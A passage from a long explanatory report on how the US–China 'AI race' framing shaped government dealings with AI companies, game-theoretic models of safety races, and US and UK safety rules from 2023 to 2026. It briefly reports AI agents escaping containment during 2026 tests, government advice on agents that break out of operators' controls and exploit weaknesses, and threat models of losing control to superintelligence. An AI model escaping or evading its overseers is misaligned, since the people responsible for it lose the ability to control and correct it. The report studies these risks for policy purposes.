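Political scientists speak of "capture" when an industry gains so much influence over officials that they serve it instead of the public. Only some of the evidence fits this description. Investors advised Trump on rules for companies like those they had funded, and Huang won permission to sell chips in China. But a captured government would not have made Nvidia write off $4.5 billion of H20 chips, issued a costly rule on overseas data centres four days after Huang resigned, or tried to drive away Anthropic's customers. Some of Anthropic's competitors gained from that punishment, but nothing in Lin's findings suggests that they arranged it.

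The opposite view, that the government directs the companies, explains the threats against Anthropic better than it explains their results. Hegseth used nearly every form of pressure he had, but Amodei kept both limits. Trump influenced Nvidia's board, but in a direction many of the company's shareholders already favoured.

Both cases are better described as a bargain, in which each side is stronger when the other can't easily replace it. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors who had not raised such concerns, and OpenAI's deal proved him right. Anthropic's position improved in April, when it had a model that agencies wanted for cyber defence. Trump treated Huang as irreplaceable and worked to get him back.

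These bargains lack terms that both sides can rely on. Anthropic had a signed agreement, a security clearance and good reviews, but Trump and Hegseth overrode them with two social media posts. The government risks losing a company's product, while the company risks having the president frighten its customers across the whole economy. The president has the upper hand over any single company, at least until a court intervenes. In Anthropic's case, Judge Lin first did so after four weeks.

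The race framing strengthens both sides. A president who says the nation must win the AI race needs the companies that could win it, so he has a reason to rescue Huang. He can also treat a company's refusal as disloyalty. Hegseth promised to replace Claude with "a better and more patriotic service", while Trump called Huang a "Great Patriot and National Treasure".

Concern for security alone does not easily explain why officials cleared Huang within two weeks, while investigations were still open, but condemned Anthropic without evidence that it would sabotage anything. One of many differences between the cases is that Anthropic, unlike Huang, had publicly refused the government something.

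Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment without any findings or hearing. In a separate brief, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the measures would discourage professional debate about "catastrophic misuse" among the people who understand the technology best.

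## Why might believing in a race make AI less safe?

Safety work takes time and computing power that a developer could use to get ahead, so one that believes it is in a race may do less safety work, even if nobody wants a disaster. Formal models of this trade-off help identify which beliefs make a race more dangerous, but they can't prove how companies or governments behave.

### Trading safety for speed

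The best-known model comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a number for its capability (its skill and resources) and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. A winner with a safety level of 0.4 has a 40 percent chance of success and a 60 percent chance of causing a disaster that hurts every team equally.

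A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is "enmity", or how much the team minds losing. A team doesn't care who builds the AI if e = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e = 1.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ (delta). The leader would like to be as safe as possible, but if it takes too many precautions, the follower can overtake it by taking fewer. To beat a leader with safety level s, the follower must lower its own safety to just under s − Δ. Its AI would then succeed with about that probability, so overtaking is worth about s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The follower stays behind as long as overtaking is worth no more than losing:

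s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

So the leader chooses a safety level of Δ/e, capped at 1. The table gives the resulting chance of disaster.

| Leader's advantage (Δ) | e = 1 | e = 0.5 | e = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 80% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 80% | 60% | 0% |
| 0.4 | 60% | 20% | 0% |

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, for example, the leader's safety level is 0.4. The follower could win only with a safety level below 0.2, so overtaking is worth slightly less than 0.2 to it. Losing is worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so the follower stays behind. If the leader raised its safety level to 0.6, the follower could win with a level of almost 0.4, while losing would be worth only 0.3. The follower would then overtake, and the less careful team would build the AI.

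More competitors usually increase the risk of disaster. If capabilities range from 0 to 1, enmity is 1 and no team knows any team's capability, including its own, the risk is 50 percent with two teams and 80 percent with five. Knowing more about capabilities can also increase the risk, because a leader that sees a close rival cuts corners to stay ahead. For two teams with enmity of 1 and capabilities between 0 and 2, the risk is zero if neither team knows either capability, 33 percent if each knows only its own and 42 percent if each knows both.

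### What talk can change

Leaders can raise the risk in this model just by changing how bad a team thinks losing would be or how far ahead it thinks it is.

Talk of national survival makes losing seem worse. Arbel and Tokson quote Vance's worry that if the United States paused AI development for safety, Americans could end up "all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", meaning AI from the People's Republic of China. Someone who believes this has an enmity close to 1. With a lead of 0.2, raising enmity from 0.5 to 1 increases the chance of disaster from 60 to 80 percent.

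Exaggerating a rival's progress has a similar effect. If enmity is 0.5 and the true lead is 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. If it wrongly believes its lead is only 0.1, it chooses 0.2, and the risk again rises from 60 to 80 percent. Talk of a race does no harm when the lead is large enough. For example, a team that knows it is 0.4 ahead can be perfectly safe until enmity exceeds 0.4.

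Some experimental evidence suggests that people respond to their position in a race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 participants played a game in pairs. In each round, a player chose either "Safe" development, which moved them one step, or "Unsafe" development, which moved them one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. Unsafe choices increased the player's risk of a setback after winning or tying, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

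Contrary to the researchers' original predictions, players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. But in further analysis, the researchers found that players chose Unsafe more often after their opponent did. Players who were behind also chose it more often than those who were ahead, although this difference was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. The setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so the game did not test how people treat a disaster that everyone would share.

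### Luck, secrecy and the number of competitors

In the 2013 model, the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck, using a parameter called decisiveness that measures how much a small lead in performance improves a state's chance of winning. With a performance lead of 0.1, a state wins about 62 percent of the time at a decisiveness of 5 and 88 percent at 20. As decisiveness grows without limit, luck disappears and the leader's safety approaches Δ/e, as in the original model.

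Cutting corners is less tempting when luck matters, because it improves the chance of winning only slightly. Luck also changes the effect of secrecy. In the simulations of Emery-Xu and colleagues, letting rivals see each other's capabilities makes a race safer if decisiveness is below about 6, because states that learn they are far apart compete less. Above that level, openness is more dangerous than secrecy, because states that learn they are close race to the bottom on safety. Enmity increases the risk whether or not states know each other's capabilities.

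Talk of a race can therefore do harm in a third way, by making rivals believe that the contest is more decisive than it is. Describing AI as a race with one finish line implies that a small lead will decide everything. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that unfounded hype about rapid and certain progress can add to the danger. Their warning does not apply if progress really is rapid, because the danger then comes from the technology itself.

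Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which both sides run risky tests along the way, so the loser's carelessness can cause harm too. Each side then benefits less from its own precautions and takes fewer of them.

More recent models focus on companies. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that when a fixed amount of resources is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed and less to safety. Above a critical number of firms, all of them race, even though each expects to be worse off when AGI arrives.

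*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs moving from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. When the labs race, this takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule on how much computing power each may spend on capability research, chosen to suit their joint interest, it takes 69 months and the chance falls to 4.1 percent. Gan takes the starting figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the results illustrate a mechanism and do not predict the future.

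According to Gan, the labs go so fast because each wants the commercial prize for arriving first and ignores the danger to other labs. The contest for the prize explains about 65 percent of the extra risk on average, or 44 percent if Gan assumes a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed. The model doesn't include governments, so companies competing for customers would still have reason to hurry if presidents stopped talking about China.

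### Deregulating to win

Politicians who cite the race usually want lighter rules. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the law professor Gilad Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that each month of extra speed does more for national security than any reduction in risk from oversight. Abiri rejects the three premises behind it, but the evidence from 2026 is more mixed.

The first premise, that a lead will last, looks weak for AI models. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* estimates that the gap between the best American and Chinese models has shrunk from 12–14 months to two or three, while Washington was tightening its chip controls. Chinese companies have narrowed the gap partly by copying American models. Arbel and Tokson cite Anthropic's finding that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million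 exchanges with its models for distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. An American company that releases a better model sooner also gives its competitors a better model to copy.

The American lead in computing power is much larger and has lasted longer. But it comes mostly from chip design, capital and export controls, and dropping safety tests would add little to it.

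The second premise is that rules slow companies down. Whether they do depends on the rule. Abiri cites companies that say clear governance helps them work faster, and research finding that regulation generally has small effects on competitiveness. Most of that research concerns environmental rules, which may be a poor guide to AI. Gan's model distinguishes between two kinds of rules. One is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's official name for AI), which six companies signed on 29 September 2026. It calls for safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed, and in the model it does not slow the labs at all. The other kind limits research directly, and in the model it makes the same progress take almost four times as long.

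Gan assumes that audits don't reduce how much research labs can do, so the first result does not show how long real audits take. Still, the comparison helps show that an argument that a speed limit would make the United States lose its lead doesn't justify abolishing a reporting requirement.

The third premise, that speed makes a country safer, is the hardest to judge. Hegseth has told the armed forces that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means getting AI to pursue the goals its makers intend. Abiri argues that deregulation makes cyberattacks and AI-generated propaganda easier in the near term, then spreads the ability to make biological weapons, and finally leaves people unable to control AGI. The AI agents that escaped containment during tests in 2026 support his concern about control.

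Developing AI quickly has also brought some security, because American agencies got Anthropic's Mythos to defend networks. A country that gets such a model first can repair its systems before its rivals have a similar one. But the lead helps only if the country uses it for defence, and it has to make the repairs quickly if rivals catch up in two or three months.

### Can the belief create the race?

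Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, argues that the story of an American race with China for global dominance began as a fiction and largely remains one. In a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he writes that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, but that almost everyone promoting the stronger versions of this story is in the West. Many of them stand to gain from it through investment or lighter rules. He thinks the actual AGI race is mainly between American companies.

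Belief in a race could start one even if none exists now. Rendall and colleagues warn that even if China is not racing, it may feel compelled to if the story of a race takes hold. Arbel and Tokson use the word "hyperstition" for a belief that comes true because people act on it. If Americans invest more because they believe China is racing, they may set off a security dilemma and then point to China's response as proof that they were right.

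In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) show when expectations can decide the outcome. In their model, two firms each choose how fast to develop AI while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible once the more advanced firm gets ahead of that knowledge. If the danger is low enough, the firms race. If it is high enough, racing at full speed regardless of the danger is no longer a stable outcome, because a leader gains by slowing down even when its rival doesn't.

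Between these extremes, both racing and pacing (staying level with safety knowledge) are stable. Both firms would be better off pacing, but neither can bring this about alone. In one numerical example, a leader that slows down against a rival who always races gets a payoff of 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 for racing immediately. If the same leader expected its rival to slow down too, pacing would be the better choice, even though the facts about the technology are unchanged.

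Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models trust directly. Each firm thinks its rival might be a type that never stops. When trust is low, both firms always continue until disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, they may either race to disaster or stop at once. When trust is high, the chance that two rational firms race forever is small. Both papers are about companies, but Fudenberg and Koh think they may also apply to the United States and China. If so, a president who insists that the other side will never slow down reduces the trust that would allow both countries to slow down.

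One objection to the idea that talk created the race is that the rivalry was real before American leaders made it a slogan, as the language of the State Council's 2017 plan suggests. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) thinks there are two real races, one between a handful of companies and another between two superpowers. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, he describes both as "barely controlled" and limited only by money and physical constraints. The State Council's language is good evidence of industrial competition, but it does not show that China was racing to AGI, so Ó hÉigeartaigh could be right about that stronger claim.

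The other objection is that belief matters only under some conditions. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms race if the danger is low enough, however much they trust each other. Leaders who disagree about the race framing may therefore be disagreeing about how dangerous AI is.

### No single finish line

Colin Kahl, who led policy at the Pentagon under Biden, makes a different criticism in *The Myth of the AI Race* (Foreign Affairs, 2026). He argues that the United States and China are competing in at least four areas rather than in a single race: the best models, computing infrastructure, influence over which technologies and standards other countries use, and AI in physical systems such as robots, factories and weapons. A lead in one does not automatically bring a lead in the others.

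Kahl thinks the most likely result is a lasting division in which each country leads in some areas. He sees computing power as America's biggest advantage. For routine jobs such as translating documents or running a customer service chatbot, the best Chinese models are already almost as good as the best American ones. He fears that selling powerful chips to China will help its companies spread cheaper AI abroad and build it into machines, even if American companies still have the best models.

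In an earlier essay, *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre counted at least five separate races, including one to bring AI into national security organisations and another to bring it into the economy while managing the disruption. In the 2013 model's terms, Kahl's argument lowers enmity, since a country that loses in one area can still do well in another. It also gives governments room to adopt safety rules that slow them a little in one area. However, several races can create several kinds of pressure, and the argument would fail if one area turned out to decide the rest.

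In a passage quoted by the Lowy Institute, the writer Dan Wang says he is sceptical of the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, but not of AI itself. He wants America to build more power plants, revive manufacturing and help companies and workers use AI, because China might do better once computing power is no longer the main bottleneck.

### The Manhattan Trap

Suppose instead that there is a finish line, and that the first country to build superintelligence (AI that far surpasses humans) could dominate all others. *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that this would make racing a worse idea. It calls the problem the "Manhattan Trap" and describes three ways a race could defeat its own purpose.

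First, a rival that expects to be permanently subordinate if the project succeeds has a strong reason to attack before then. China could sabotage American data centres with cyberattacks or limited military strikes, and the conflict could escalate. The project would be hard to hide, because large projects use a lot of electricity and employ well-known researchers. Second, losing control of a system more powerful than the world's armed forces would be catastrophic, and a race would leave its makers little time to learn how to keep control. Third, the few people in charge of a system that could defeat any foreign army could also use it to overpower Congress, the courts and the police at home, so a race meant to defend democracy might end it in the country that wins.

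This argument is strong largely because it accepts the racers' own premise that superintelligence would be decisive. That premise implies that racing invites attack, and without it there is less reason to race. A supporter of racing could reply that China might not notice in time, or might not dare to strike a nuclear power. Either could be true, but relying on them would make American safety depend on China's ignorance or restraint.

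The article concludes that the two countries face a "trust dilemma", in which each prefers mutual restraint and races only because it expects the other to. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so a government would keep racing even if it were sure that its rival had stopped. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) assumes that governments care more about relative power than about safety, and therefore describes the contest as a prisoner's dilemma.

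According to AI Frontiers, intelligence agencies would be able to watch for a superintelligence project because its computing centres would look very different from those used for ordinary AI. This argument is less convincing than it was in 2025. Companies now build enormous data centres for commercial work, and it may be hard to tell from outside whether one is serving customers or training a far more powerful model.

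### The case for keeping a lead

People who want the United States to stay ahead can also argue that its lead makes AI safer, and much of their argument follows from the same models. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a larger lead allows more precautions. With an enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 80 percent to 20 percent as the lead grows from 0.1 to 0.4. A government that protects its companies' models from theft and denies its rivals chips may therefore give its developers time to be careful.

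It also matters who wins. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) reports that both Altman and Amodei think a more democratic world depends on democracies developing AGI before authoritarian states do. Democracies appear to take more care to limit casualties in war, so Emery-Xu and colleagues consider what happens if autocracies also worry less about AI disasters. Races involving an autocracy are then more dangerous, and a democracy cuts its own precautions in response. It is uncertain whether autocracies are less careful with AI. Xi has called for keeping AI under human control, while Hegseth has told his forces to accept imperfect alignment.

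Slowing down alone may achieve little. In Gan's model, when one lab adopts the careful pace, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the industry's risk falls less than it would under a common rule. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* finds that a country that pauses for safety loses relative security if its opponent continues. Aschenbrenner called an international safety treaty "fanciful", according to *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*. If he is right, a government has to either lead or follow, and following a less careful rival could be more dangerous than leading.

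Even a lead of a few months may be enough to give a country a decisive strategic advantage. In Gan's scenario, AI speeds up AI research, so the labs take about 15 months to cover the first half of the capability scale and only three months to cover the second. A country three months behind would be just halfway when the leader finished. Today's small gap between American and Chinese models could then become very large when it mattered most.

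This possibility is the best reason to take the race seriously, but also a reason not to hurry. Gan assigns three quarters of the total hazard to the second half of the scale, so rushing is most dangerous in the same months when a lead would be worth most. Past experience also suggests that rivals recover. Asia Society notes that America's nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. Arbel and Tokson add that many of China's nuclear systems are not connected to networks, so they would be hard for even a very advanced AI to disable.

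Supporters of a lead must also explain how it would make AI safer. The philosopher Toby Ord studied the secrecy around the atomic bomb and concluded that even with security like that at Los Alamos, the main American bomb laboratory, key ideas would leak and rivals would stay close behind (summarised in Hatz, 2025, *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*). Developers who postponed safety work until just before they had powerful AI would then have almost no time for it.

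Gan's figures allow a rough estimate of how much a short lead could reduce the risk. At racing speed, each month of delay lowers the cumulative hazard by about 0.083, from a total of 1.39. If all three labs used a three-month lead to slow down, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 percent to about 68 percent at best. The common rule, which adds more than four years, lowers it to 4.1 percent. A short lead is worth having on these numbers, but it can't replace an agreement that also binds the rival.

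A lead may increase the danger if the rivalry is bitter enough. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, in which Emery-Xu and colleagues model how states deploy risky technologies, finds that a moderately hostile country that is behind waits to use a dangerous technology until it has caught up. It also finds that a wider gap between rivals lowers risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. A government that wants its lead to make AI safer therefore has a reason not to tell its rival that losing would mean permanent defeat.

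## What has the framing done to safety rules?

If belief in a race makes governments less careful, the effect should show up in the rules they write. Since January 2025 the US government has repealed one set of AI safety rules, tried twice to stop the states from writing their own, and then created a review of powerful new models. Officials justified most of these actions, both removing rules and adding them, by saying that America must lead in AI. Their stated reasons alone are therefore not enough to determine how the race framing affected the rules.

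### The repeal of Biden's order

Biden's October 2023 order made companies tell the government about their most powerful models. *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), as the order is titled in the Federal Register, covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Companies had to report how they were training each model, how they protected it from theft, and how it did in red-team tests, which look for dangerous behaviour. Until the government wrote its own guidance, they also had to report the results of any tests of whether the model could help make biological weapons, find flaws in software or copy itself.

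Companies did not need permission to train or release a model, but they had to submit the reports. This requirement was the main federal safety rule for frontier models, and Biden based it on a national defence law, the Defense Production Act. Hegseth later threatened to use the same law against Anthropic.

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (White House, 2025) lists it 59th of 78 orders and memoranda. In the document, Trump justified the whole list with complaints about diversity programmes, open borders and "climate extremism", and did not mention China or a contest over AI.

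Three days later, officials gave a reason closer to the race framing. *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America's AI Leadership* (2025), the White House fact sheet for Trump's next AI order, presents the repeal as a promise kept and describes Biden's requirements as a threat to "American technological leadership". In that order, Executive Order 14179, Trump told officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever might obstruct American dominance.

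Trump also ordered a rewrite of the rules for the government's use of AI. Under Biden, agencies had to show that their AI tools weren't harming the public or stop using them, Fortune (2025) reported. Changing that rule does little to help OpenAI or Google train models faster, so a race with China is a poor explanation for it. Trump had promised the repeal before he took office, and would probably have done it even if nobody had mentioned a race.

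### The ten-year ban that failed

After the repeal, some in Congress tried to stop the states from regulating AI. On 22 May 2025 the House passed Trump's tax and spending bill, which included a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* notes that supporters warned of losing an AI arms race to China without the ban. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, had raised the idea that month at a hearing called "Winning the AI Race", where Altman told him it was "very difficult to imagine" complying with 50 different sets of rules. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) reports that the ban was the top priority of Microsoft, Meta and other large technology companies, and that Sacks and Kratsios backed it from the White House.

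Senate Republicans tied the ban to federal money by limiting certain subsidies for broadband or AI infrastructure to states that held back from regulating AI. According to Inside Privacy, opponents included legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors. Axios (2025) reported that Republican senators who objected thought their own states had valuable AI laws and disliked putting popular broadband grants at risk.

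One of these senators was Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state protects musicians from AI imitations of their voices. She did not oppose preemption as such, but the Daily Caller News Foundation quotes her as saying that Congress should first pass its own laws on children's online safety and privacy. Her objection concerned a different harm and did not answer the argument about China, since rules against copying a singer's voice have little to do with who builds the most capable model.

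The Senate removed the ban on 1 July 2025 by 99 votes to one, but the race argument was stronger than this margin suggests. Blackburn and Cruz had agreed on a five-year ban with exemptions for child safety and artists, and Cruz said it could have "passed easily" if she had not backed out. After she did, even Cruz voted to remove the ban, as Brown and O'Brien (2025) reported for the Associated Press. He listed China among those who "hated the moratorium", along with Newsom and left-wing groups that he accused of wanting "woke AI", but did not mention the Republican governors who had also opposed it.

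Supporters of the moratorium kept making the race argument after they lost the Senate vote. Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, told StateScoop that America could not win while "shackling" its companies with conflicting state rules. Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who led the opposition with Blackburn, also wanted the country to lead, and said the result would let Congress write a federal framework that "accelerates U.S. leadership" (Senate Commerce Committee, *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*).

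### The December order against state laws

Five months later Trump tried to achieve much of the same thing without Congress. His order of 11 December 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), contains the plainest statement of the race argument in any of these texts: "To win, United States AI companies must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation." He added that 50 sets of rules burden start-ups, that some states regulate business beyond their borders, and that state laws increasingly force "ideological bias" into AI models. The only law he singled out was Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which does not concern catastrophic risks or China.

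A president can't repeal a state law by executive order, so Trump used indirect methods. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states, and the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws. States on the list would lose part of their remaining broadband money, to the extent that federal law allows. The failed ban had also used broadband money to put pressure on states. Other agencies were to consider attaching similar conditions to their grants, and his advisers were to draft a preemption law for Congress.

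Trump asked his advisers to leave state child safety laws out of the draft, which addressed one of the objections that had helped defeat the ban. He made no exception for laws about catastrophic risk. He also wanted the Commerce Department to identify laws that might violate the Constitution by forcing developers to disclose information. A law that makes companies publish their safety plans could be one of them.

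### Safety institutes without "safety"

Britain and the United States both removed "safety" from the names of their institutes for testing AI models. Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. He said in a written statement to the UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (2025), that the new name better described what the team had always done. The institute would study AI's use in weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, work more closely with defence and intelligence bodies, and add a team on criminal misuse.

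Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", according to Computing's *UK’s AI Safety Institute drops ‘safety’*, but his department also announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* calls this a significant departure from its 2023 mandate. The institute still covers the danger that worries many AI safety researchers most. Kyle told Parliament that risks might come from "the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them, and that Britain must not ignore this.

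The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Kyle had cited security when he renamed his institute, but in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. Most of the tasks he then gave CAISI concern national security. It would test models for "demonstrable risks" such as help with cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, search foreign models for hidden backdoors, and assess the state of international competition. It would also oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other governments.

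Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Carvao (2025), writing at the Harvard Kennedy School, saw a shift from long-term risks and public accountability to speed and competitiveness. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, saw the institute's core mission continuing under a new name.

The centre's later work mostly supports MacKenzie. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* from NIST, the standards agency that houses the centre. It had just signed new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its older agreements to fit Lutnick's instructions and the Action Plan, but NIST did not describe the changes.

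In October 2026 the centre returned to loss of control, a risk missing from Lutnick's list of examples. It joined the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, in publishing voluntary advice on AI agents that break out of their operators' controls without instruction. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) calls it the first government effort of its kind. Under the advice, developers should expect that agents will "frequently locate and exploit" weaknesses, and should assess the risks before they start a training run. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that NIST presented the advice as progress on a recommendation in the Action Plan, whose title, *Winning the Race*, frames AI as a contest.

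The centre may not be able to continue this work for long. Its name has changed again, to match the government's term "Super Intelligence". In November, Head Topics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void* reported that it had stopped publishing its safety assessments and had no permanent director. Its staff were reporting informally to a White House office. Its annual budget is $10 million, far less than its British counterpart's.

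### The June 2026 order

On 2 June 2026, sixteen months after the repeal, Trump signed a safety measure of his own, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which asks developers to let the government examine their most capable models early. It resembles Biden's order more than Trump's earlier statements would suggest, though it is weaker in most respects.

| | Biden's order, October 2023 | Trump's order, June 2026 |
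|---|---|---|
| Obligation | Compulsory | Voluntary |
| Models covered | Those above a public threshold of computing power | Those above a classified threshold of cyber capability |
| What the government gets | Reports on training, security and test results | Access to the model for up to 30 days |
| Dangers covered | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, evasion of human control | Cyberattacks |
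| Permission needed for release | No | No |

Trump went further than Biden in one respect, as Biden's reporting rule did not require companies to hand over the model itself. Under Trump's order, the 30 days come before the developer shares the model with other "trusted partners", which the government helps to choose. These partners get early access so that they can make critical infrastructure more secure. The public release may come later still, although press coverage described the 30 days as a review before release.

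Trump again wrote of refusing to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation", and then justified the review by citing the "new national security considerations" that advanced AI brings. The accompanying White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), adds the aim of remaining the global leader. *Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence Expands Cybersecurity, Federal Oversight* (Austin and Barsky, 2026) calls the order a notable shift for an administration that had championed a nearly hands-off approach.

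Trump was due to sign a broader version of the order on 21 May but put it off, saying he disliked "certain aspects" of it. He reportedly changed his mind after calls from technology executives and from Sacks, who had by then left his post (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). According to the law firm King & Spalding, Senator Bernie Sanders said the final version "does almost nothing to protect Americans" because it is voluntary.

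It is hard to tell whether Sanders is right. The government finished the details of the review in August but had not published them a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" models but did not say which companies were taking part, according to DiMolfetta's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026).

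### California and New York

States continued to pass safety laws despite the pressure from Washington. In September 2025 Newsom signed California's SB 53, a year after he vetoed SB 1047. SB 53 requires the largest frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December, days after Trump's order against state AI laws. Anyone can read the safety plans that companies publish for California, so these laws have effects well beyond the two states.

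The law firm Mayer Brown, in a summary on Mondaq, describes Trump's December order as a response to AI bills in Colorado, California, New York and elsewhere. By October 2026, Illinois required safety audits, California had created a process for approving AI auditors, and Congress was considering the FRONTIER Act, which had many of the same elements. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) links the wave of state laws to more powerful models and to recent break-ins by AI agents.

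California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, which would have made companies test their models before release, but signed SB 53, which mostly makes them disclose what they already do. The rivalry with China continued throughout, and opponents can more easily argue that America would lose its lead through compulsory testing than through disclosure. That may explain the different outcomes, but Newsom may have had other reasons, and two bills are a small sample.

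### Did the framing cause these decisions?

Most decisions to loosen rules have several possible explanations. Many Republicans favour light regulation of business anyway. Fewer rules save AI companies money and trouble. After the 2024 election, Trump's supporters expected him to undo what Biden had done. Each of these would have pushed policy in the same direction as the race framing, so a speech about China shortly before a repeal is weak evidence that the framing caused it.

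It is more useful to look at cases where officials made the same argument and got different results.

| Federal decision | Did supporters cite a race or American leadership? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Repeal of Biden's order, January 2025 | Only three days afterwards | Compulsory reports ended |
| Ban on state AI laws, July 2025 | Yes | The Senate removed it |
| Order against state laws, December 2025 | Yes | Pressure on states, but no direct repeal |
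| Review of frontier models, June 2026 | Yes | New voluntary safety check |

The House passed the ban on state laws and the Senate rejected it within six weeks, after hearing the same argument for it. But House members were voting on a huge tax bill that included the ban, and many probably supported the bill for reasons unrelated to AI. The Senate voted on the ban alone, and objections from senators' own governors and constituents outweighed the general claim about China. Trump did not need votes for the December order, so those objections had less force, although he did make the exception for child safety.

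Trump's two policies on frontier models also make a useful comparison. His party, his views on regulation and his language about dominance changed little between January 2025 and June 2026, but AI became much better at finding flaws in software. Crowell & Moring think the June order responded to this danger. If so, leaders who talk about a race can still adopt safety measures once a threat is concrete enough, especially if it is to the nation's own computer networks. The reported calls from Sacks and technology executives suggest that industry then helped limit the measure.

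Britain's example helps to rule out a purely American explanation. Kyle moved his institute towards security even though his Labour government had made no promise to undo Biden's policies. But he announced the change three days after Vance's speech in Paris, so he may have had Washington's preferences in mind.

Biden's record also counts against a simple link between rivalry and deregulation. His officials restricted chip sales because they feared China's progress. He wrote in his 2023 order that rapid advances in AI compelled America to lead "for the sake of our security", and he used that argument to support compulsory reporting.

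On this evidence, the race framing probably affects what kind of rules American officials are willing to adopt more than whether they adopt any. Since January 2025, the administration's main measures for frontier models have all been voluntary, and Trump explicitly ruled out a licensing requirement in the June order. He took a similar position, less explicitly, in the White House accord that September. Companies also prefer voluntary rules, so this conclusion is uncertain. The unpublished drafts of the May 2026 order would be better evidence, since they could show which clauses were removed after the phone calls and what reasons the callers gave.

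### Does security language lower the standard?

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that officials are becoming willing to accept more danger with military AI, even as the rules stay in place. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research group that is critical of the technology industry.

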